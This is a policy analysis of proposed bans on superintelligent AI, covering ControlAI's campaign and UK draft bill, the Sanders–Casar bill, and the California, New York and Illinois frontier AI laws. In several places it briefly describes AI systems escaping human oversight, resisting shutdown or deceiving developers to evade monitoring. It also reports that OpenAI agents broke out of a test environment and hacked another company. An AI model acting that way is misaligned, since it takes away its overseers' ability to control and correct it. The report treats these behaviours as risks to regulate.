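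The group has used the same method elsewhere with fewer people. In Canada, one employee met 100 legislators in about nine months. The Canadian Parliament also held a series of hearings on AI risk, which ControlAI credits to its own work, and Miotti testified at them. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that one employee in Canada and one in Germany had together briefed more than 100 legislators by March 2026. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices, also in about nine months. ControlAI puts its total across the four countries at more than 300 legislators.

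ControlAI reuses its wording across borders, sometimes without adapting it. Its *Campaign Statement* page for Germany calls protecting Germans from superintelligence a national security priority, then calls on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it, a sentence evidently taken from the Canadian campaign. The same page names Matthias David Mieves as a supporter and invites members of the House of Lords to sign. The German text, and presumably the Canadian original, goes further than the British statement by calling for a prohibition.

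### What the 2026 assessment measured

The assessment compares ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight British campaigns, including Zero Hour, which wants a Climate and Nature Bill; the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on EU membership; and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008. For each campaign, lgonza and a co-author collected figures on how fast it recruited politicians and how many staff it used. They also listed the advantages it had at launch, such as founders who knew Parliament or a public that already cared about the issue.

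ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 for each of its three British parliamentary staff, and had none of the six advantages on the list. The co-authors concluded that its campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and recommended that donors give ControlAI more money.

The finding on speed is better supported than the finding on efficiency. ControlAI's 125 signatories include members of devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's 246 supporters are all MPs and peers. ControlAI gained the support of about 70 MPs and peers a year, or 23 per staff member. Zero Hour gained about 45 a year with one or two parliamentary staff, or between 22 and 45 per staff member. The assessment also compares ControlAI's first 16 months with averages over five years or more for some other campaigns, and campaigns tend to sign up their most willing supporters early.

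The co-authors disclosed a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. The co-authors also acknowledged that some signatories might have reached the same views without a briefing, and that signatures are not policy.

Between late 2024 and late 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry or its allies and about one with ControlAI. The group had concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who can introduce a bill but have little say over whether it gets parliamentary time.

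### The "kill switch" amendment

Before he introduced the bill, Sobel tried to add an emergency power to legislation that the government had already given parliamentary time. On 18 March 2026 he proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

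The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular exercises. They could have challenged an order in the High Court and would have had to take safety measures before restarting.

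ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* highlights the amendment's definition of superintelligence as AI systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend ...". The definition had a limited role. Ministers would have had to consider superintelligence in a report on the causes of emergencies, but building it would not have been illegal, and the shutdown power depended on there being an emergency, not on whether a system met the definition.

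By the summer Sobel was urging the House of Lords to take the idea forward. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed an amendment, which he called a "vital safety net". The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a kill switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it. That is true of a model running in several countries, but the amendment would still have let a British minister stop one that depended on British data centres.

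### Definition and precursors in the British bill

ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The group published it on 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel presented it (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention human-level intelligence, benchmarks or training compute, so it contains no number that could go out of date. Another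 country could adopt it by substituting its own name and institutions.

However, a developer can't easily tell during training whether a model could overcome an army, and a test that proved it could might come too late. The drafters therefore also regulate three kinds of "precursor":

- **Resources** are measurable inputs to building a superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list compute, which here means the capacity of specialised AI hardware, and may add others.
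- **Skills** are abilities whose improvement suggests that an AI system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. An ability counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the work and no person approves each major stage beforehand.

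Large suppliers of compute would keep a register of their customers, the amounts supplied and the known purposes. Any supplier that suspected someone of using its compute to commit an offence would have to report it. Developers would have to take precautions against improving the listed skills, including filtering their training data and avoiding training that rewards those skills. Intentionally working on an accelerant would be a crime.

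### Offences and enforcement

Developing a superintelligence, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, would be an offence, as would intentionally deploying or operating one. Work designed to materially improve a listed skill counts as work to facilitate superintelligence. A company could therefore commit the main offence by deliberately training a model to be much better at autonomous hacking, even if it did not want to build a superintelligence.

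A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its work was meant to do good, or that it had followed a voluntary code. The safety frameworks that frontier companies publish would therefore not protect them unless the law required those frameworks. If a developer improved a listed skill by accident, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk, but would still have to decide whether the developer had behaved unreasonably.

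Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus daily fines while the offence continued. A court would have to order the forfeiture of relevant models, data and hardware, and normally their destruction. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Employees who took part could also be guilty, unless they did not intend the offence, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. Ministers would have to create protections for whistleblowers and for people who report their own accidents.

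Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting its developer watch the tests or keep the results. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of a listed skill, even if the developer had complied with the law. This power would restore part of the kill switch that the government rejected.

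The bill would not criminalise activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so it has a shorter reach than APHR's model law. A company could avoid prosecution by moving a project abroad, as long as it did not carry out a substantial part of the work in Britain or direct work there.

The ban would take effect three months after enactment, but much of the rest of the law would depend on regulations. The Home Secretary would choose the precautions, the size of some fines and the reporting thresholds for compute suppliers. A minister who disliked the law could write weak regulations, although the draft requires ministers to publish their reasoning and review it at least every six months. The published draft also contains mistakes. For example, the provision that sets the penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to a subsection about the Home Secretary's reviews instead of the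 one that creates the offence.

### The duty to seek a treaty

The Home Secretary would have to seek an international agreement to ban superintelligence worldwide and restrict its precursors. The agreement should include inspections, a way for other states to join later, and measures to induce reluctant states to join. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international ministerial meeting in each half of the year. They would also report to Parliament every year on the risks and on progress toward an agreement.

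Parliament can require ministers to negotiate and to explain themselves, but it can't require other countries to agree. ControlAI nevertheless wants national law to come first and to push governments toward a treaty, which reverses the Inter-Parliamentary Union's sequence.

### Sobel's presentation and the government's refusal

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He said it could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

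The bill was a private member's bill, so it needed the government's help, which the government refused to give. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day of the speech that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking the government to support the bill and asking for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories, who included members of Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. The letter named the bill, so it is much stronger evidence of support for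 the ban than the 125 signatures on ControlAI's statement.

The Commons set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026. The bill does not appear to have advanced since then. Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but argued that it would make the government face the threat.

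### The British government's position

Labour promised binding regulation of the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to provide it. Ministers have emphasised evidence and research instead. In a written parliamentary answer in December 2025, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but the government had to take the possibility seriously. He said the role of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was to build up evidence on the risks. In the Lords the following month, the government pointed to the institute's tests and its research project of up to £15 million on keeping advanced AI controllable (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)).

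Pressure grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead on AI regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

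On 30 November, Burnham set out a plan to use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026). He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

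The September letter asked for a domestic ban and for diplomacy through the G20. Burnham's plan includes diplomacy, but on a set of principles rather than a prohibition, and it delays any domestic legislation. ControlAI's campaign may have contributed to the plan, though its effect would be hard to separate from that of the summer's incidents.

### Dates and definitions of the Sanders–Casar bill

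Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel presented his. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was not yet available. The sponsors introduced the American bill and released its text on 23 September, so the British bill reached a legislature first.

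Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the sponsors had changed the definition to require that a system exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system that could disempower humanity.

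The earlier wording, a permanent ban on systems that match humans, might have immediately covered models already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. The later version leaves more room for such models, though the bill would still pause development of the most advanced systems.

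### The two bills side by side

The American column below follows the sponsors' release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted.

| Provision | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
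| Other advanced AI | No general pause; limits on four dangerous skills and a ban on automated AI research | Pause on advanced development until a new regulator has rules and a review process |
| Regulator | Home Secretary, who may delegate enforcement | New cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Penalties for individuals | Up to life in prison | Up to 20 years in prison |
| Penalties for companies | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | "Corporate death penalty" |
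| Foreign policy | Duty to seek a treaty, hold regular ministerial meetings and report to Parliament | Policy of seeking agreements, working with allies and using measures such as export controls |

The biggest difference between the bills is the American bill's pause on advanced development. The British bill would let a company continue to develop general-purpose models if it took the required precautions. Under the American bill, a company would have to stop advanced development until the new department had written its rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Creating a cabinet department takes time, so the pause could last for years.

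The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The British drafters gave comparable powers to existing institutions, with inspections under the Home Secretary and destruction by court order. This arrangement would be quicker to set up, and the AI Security Institute already has people who test models.

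The American sponsors compared the prison terms they proposed to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A "corporate death penalty" normally means dissolving a company, a harsher punishment than the British fine, although the British requirement to destroy models and hardware could also put a company out of business.

The American bill has a foreign policy tool that few countries could match, because the United States can restrict exports of the advanced chips that AI developers need. Britain would have to rely mostly on persuasion.

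### Whether the bills share a text

ControlAI drafted the British bill, but there is no evidence that it drafted the American one. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties. Miotti cited the Sanders–Casar bill as a sign of momentum but did not say it came from that draft.

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill do not seem to have adopted ControlAI's draft for Congress. Miotti described that draft as prohibiting superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, and presented this as an alternative to "pacing" all AI. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development, which Miotti wanted to avoid.

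The wording also suggests that the bills were drafted separately. The British definition depends on a list of national authorities, while the American one depends on human cognitive performance and the disempowerment of humanity. The American summaries do not use the British terms for precursors. Both bills deal with hacking, dangerous weapons and AI that conducts AI research, but people concerned about superintelligence commonly raise all three, so the sponsors could have included them without drawing on ControlAI's text.

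ControlAI's briefings could still have influenced the American bill indirectly, since its staff had visited more than 90 congressional offices. Pinsent Masons reported that the group was working with legislators in other countries to introduce similar bans. If a Canadian or German legislator introduced a bill with the British definition or the three kinds of precursor, ControlAI's text would clearly be working as a model law. So far, the text is known to have been introduced only once, in the United Kingdom, the country the group wrote it for.

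### Prospects in Congress

Sanders and Casar need Republican votes to pass their bill. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Both sponsors come from the progressive wing of American politics, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, whereas Sobel's supporters come from several British parties.

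The day before the bill appeared, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams. Trump used the word as a new name for AI in general, so the speech is weak evidence of his views on machines that could overpower governments, but it leaves little doubt that the administration opposes a pause. Vice President Vance sounded more cautious. Miotti quoted him as telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop."

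The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. The sponsors said it should be a priority for Democrats whenever their party controlled both chambers. Its supporters in the industry include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the bill alongside wider calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI development.

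### Vague definitions

Both definitions describe what a system could do, which is harder to measure than training compute. A prosecutor would have to prove that a model could seriously damage national security by overcoming the state, probably without any incident as evidence. The American test raises other questions, such as which domains count and whose performance represents humanity's. AI already beats people at many tasks and fails at others that people find easy, so experts could disagree for years about whether a model met the test.

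The wording could also cover systems that few people would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking system, for example, might meet the British definition if it could evade the police and intelligence services and do serious damage. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026) notes that even "artificial intelligence" has no universally accepted definition.

The British drafters use precursors so that a regulator can check a compute register or inspect a developer's training precautions without deciding whether a model is superintelligent. This makes the bill more workable, but it shifts the uncertainty to the word "material", which determines when an improvement in a skill could expose a developer to a life sentence. The draft relies on what a qualified evaluator would consider a meaningful increase and lets the Home Secretary specify tests as evidence. Companies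 would probably want those tests before the ban took effect, but the draft does not guarantee that.

### Rivals abroad

A national ban does not bind developers in other countries. If Britain or the United States stopped and China did not, the ban might only change who built a superintelligence first. Sobel replies that a superintelligence would not benefit the country that built it, because nobody could control it. The former British defence secretary Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing such a technology, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it.

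Much depends on whether governments believe they could lose control of a superintelligence. A government that expected to keep control would see a large military and economic advantage in having one, and its rivals would have reason to fear that advantage. Governments can negotiate without settling whether a superintelligence could be controlled, but they probably would not accept intrusive inspections unless they seriously feared losing control.

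Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wants a coalition of strong countries instead of a global regulator. The plan includes agreements with individual countries, "credible deterrence", and verification that uses the West's existing leverage over AI chips. This is a more realistic answer to the problem of rivals than relying on goodwill, but it depends heavily on the United States, where the president opposes restrictions. A British law could start talks and provide a text for other countries to copy, but Britain does not control the supply of chips.

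### Lost benefits

The other main objection is that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of more capable AI. Trump told the UN that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that the United States would not stifle its growth. ControlAI answers that it wants to stop only superintelligence and that other AI is vital for science, defence and the economy. Sobel made the same distinction in the Commons.

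The British text fits this distinction imperfectly. A general-purpose model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking too, so the draft would require developers to identify and manage abilities that transfer to the listed skills. These precautions could affect ordinary coding assistants, although they must be proportionate to the risk. Investors hope for AI agents that can run a profitable business by themselves, but such agents might also have the prohibited skill of acquiring money. The ban on automated AI research would affect work that companies already do, unless people approved each major stage in advance.

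The American bill is harder to defend because its pause applies to advanced AI in general. Its sponsors blame the companies. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and say that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Sanders told reporters that it was better to be called an alarmist than to be "asleep at the wheel". The case for a pause is persuasive if the danger is near and the pause is short. It weakens the longer the new department takes to write its rules, because people would go without better medicines and services in the meantime. The sponsors have not said how long that might be.

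## US state laws on frontier AI: one approach in several legislatures

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, and the three laws cover almost the same companies and impose almost the same duties. No treaty required the states to act, and President Trump's administration spent much of the period trying to stop them. No other shared approach to frontier AI has become law in several legislatures in this way.

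The members of these legislatures, however, work in one language under one federal constitution, and the companies they regulate sell to a single national market. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, the first state to act, so it could enforce its law against them at home. Legislators copied from one another's bills, as American legislators do on many subjects, and California's statute became the model. No network wrote a model law for the states to adopt.

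### SB 1047 and the governor's expert report

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, would have placed duties on auditors and operators of large computing clusters as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. It included a "kill switch" provision for shutting down models that passed certain risk thresholds, along with their copies and modified versions. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

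Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency and also recommended third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections.

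Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the experts' recommendations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and lists how legislators lightened it further to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. They also dropped a requirement for annual independent audits. According to an earlier analysis by the same committee, the audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

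Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, although it applies only to models above a compute threshold, the feature he had criticized in SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenue. Its duties are lighter than SB 1047's, which explains his change of mind better than his stated objection does. Legislators refused to let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend updates to the definitions every year, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

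### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's copy of the enacted *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model has some duties, but most of the law applies only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would be exempt from most of the law, however capable its models were.

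Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS found only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The real number is probably higher, because developers rarely publish their training compute and the law also counts compute from every later stage of training.

The law is about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

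- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's term for a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights (the numerical parameters needed to copy the model) and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

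The law does not set a standard for what a framework must achieve. A company with a weak framework complies if it describes its approach to each topic and follows it. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. The law offers some protection by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

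A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential. SB 53 therefore covers models that a developer has trained but not released, which are missing from the regional networks' model laws.

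All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Legislators defined these incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Either event would be an important warning even if nobody were hurt, but a company could lawfully choose not to report many such warnings.

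The whistleblower protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported. These protections would not cover a researcher who learned of a danger outside their own job, although California's general whistleblower law might help.

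The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with more than $500 million in revenue, while EU fines can reach 3% of global turnover. The damage to a company's reputation from publicly breaking its own framework will probably deter it more than the fine.

### The New York and Illinois laws

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California settled the text of SB 53, so New York could not have copied the final Californian law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act used SB 1047's main thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered cheaper models that a developer had distilled from larger ones, probably in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

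Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and the final version is much closer to SB 53. New York adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds and dropped its own separate rule for distilled models. It also lowered the number of casualties in its definition of catastrophic harm from 100 to 50, as California had done. Legislators had removed whistleblower protections, and the signed text no longer included independent audits, which had met fierce opposition. New York used a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that its governors often negotiate when they sign a bill, to add the risk of losing control of a model.

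Illinois used both laws as models. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act is very similar to the other two laws in scope and substance, and the main difference is its audits. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports.

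| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main thresholds | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Copied from California, replacing a test based on computing costs | Scope very similar to the other two |
| Safety framework | Developer must publish and follow it | Same basic duty | Same basic duty, with audits |
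| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | Tightened to 72 hours | 15 days, according to CSIS |
| Independent audits | Dropped; developer reports whether it used outside evaluators | Dropped; similar disclosure | Required every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblowers | Protection and an anonymous internal channel | Dropped | Protection, an anonymous internal channel and a state hotline |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general alone enforces the law |

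CSIS's figure for the Illinois reporting deadline is uncertain because some press accounts give 72 hours. All three states require reports within 24 hours when there is an imminent threat to life. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the Illinois whistleblower rules stronger than California's, but two of the features it cites, the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, were already in that state's SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum Illinois penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

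The Illinois audits check only whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully follows a poor framework. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a similar proposal from OpenAI because the audited company would pay the auditor and hardly anyone is yet qualified to do the work. Khan suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent, since only about five laboratories need checking. Illinois has given the private audit market until 2028 to develop.

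The governors also shaped the laws. Newsom vetoed one bill and commissioned the report behind the next, and New York's text became more like California's before it was final. Neither governor sponsored a bill, so the laws still fit the description of legislation without an executive mandate, but legislators had to write them within limits the governors set.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and Utah

CSIS also covers bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, both at an earlier stage of discussion in June 2026. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, follows SB 53 closely. It has the same thresholds and 15-day deadline, and it lets companies decide whether to use outside auditors as long as they disclose what they did.

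Michigan's HB 4668 is more demanding in some ways. It would require independent audits and cover any model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. These criteria might cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's R1, which SB 53 would probably miss. But Michigan's bill lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS considered the bill far from final approval and thought the audit requirement might be dropped, as it was in California.

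Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew a similar bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill would require safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who speak out. Democratic governors signed all three enacted laws, so a Utah law would show that the approach can also succeed in a Republican state.

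### How the text spread

The clearest public sign of cooperation between the lead sponsors of the three laws is a letter to companies that they published on 3 September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes signed for New York, Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen for Illinois, and Wiener for California. They asked frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, and to keep it until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

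The five legislators did not discuss aligning state laws or promise to promote a common bill. Their statement came two months after Illinois enacted its law, so it shows they were working together by then, but not that they had drafted the laws together. It also suggests they considered their own laws insufficient. None of the three laws slows development, and the sponsors judged that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They added that a voluntary framework should not replace government action.

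The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a standing bipartisan forum for state legislators with members from most states, is the closest American equivalent of a parliamentary network on AI. Its best-known members worked mainly on bills in Connecticut and Colorado about automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, and the group does not appear to have written legislative text on frontier AI. It may still have helped legislators meet and compare drafts. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts, but does not name the group or describe how they coordinated.

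Advocacy groups played a more visible part. In California, organizations can officially sponsor a bill that a legislator authors, and three sponsored SB 53: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. According to CSIS, many of the same civil society organizations worked on the state bills and the EU's Code of Practice, in some cases with money from the same philanthropists. An organization that works in several capitals can carry wording between them without a formal network, much as ControlAI did with its campaign statements.

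Developers also had reason to want states to pass similar laws, because a company that must comply with one state's law could then use the same framework in the others. Anthropic supported SB 53 and proposed its own transparency framework for state, federal or international legislators. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the journalist Rebecca Kern said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. Both companies took part in the Illinois negotiations.

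OpenAI turned this preference into a political strategy it calls "reverse federalism". In a June 2026 blueprint, which Khan reprints and annotates, the company argued that the states had developed a common legal framework, and that Congress should adopt it nationally and then preempt state laws on the same risks.

Passing similar laws also offered legislators protection against preemption by Congress. The main argument for preemption is that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of 50 different laws, which is less persuasive when the laws are nearly the same. Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that aligned rules in New York and California could help both withstand a federal challenge. Lawmakers estimate that New York, California and Illinois together account for about 40% of the American AI market (Capitol News Illinois,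 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have essentially created a national framework without federal action.

### Attempts at preemption

Congress first tried to block state AI laws in 2025, with a ten-year moratorium in a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Another attempt, through the annual defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

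The administration then acted on its own. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules could override some state AI laws.

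None of these steps repealed a state law, because an executive order or policy statement cannot do that by itself. They may still have pressured legislators. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. Colorado's law covered AI used in decisions about people, not frontier models. Illinois enacted its frontier law two months later.

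The administration also became more worried about the most capable models. According to CSIS, it considered mandatory pre-release review after Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself in April 2026. The order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme, and it came after California and New York had enacted their laws, so it cannot have caused them. The government already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these did not require any state to legislate.

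### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

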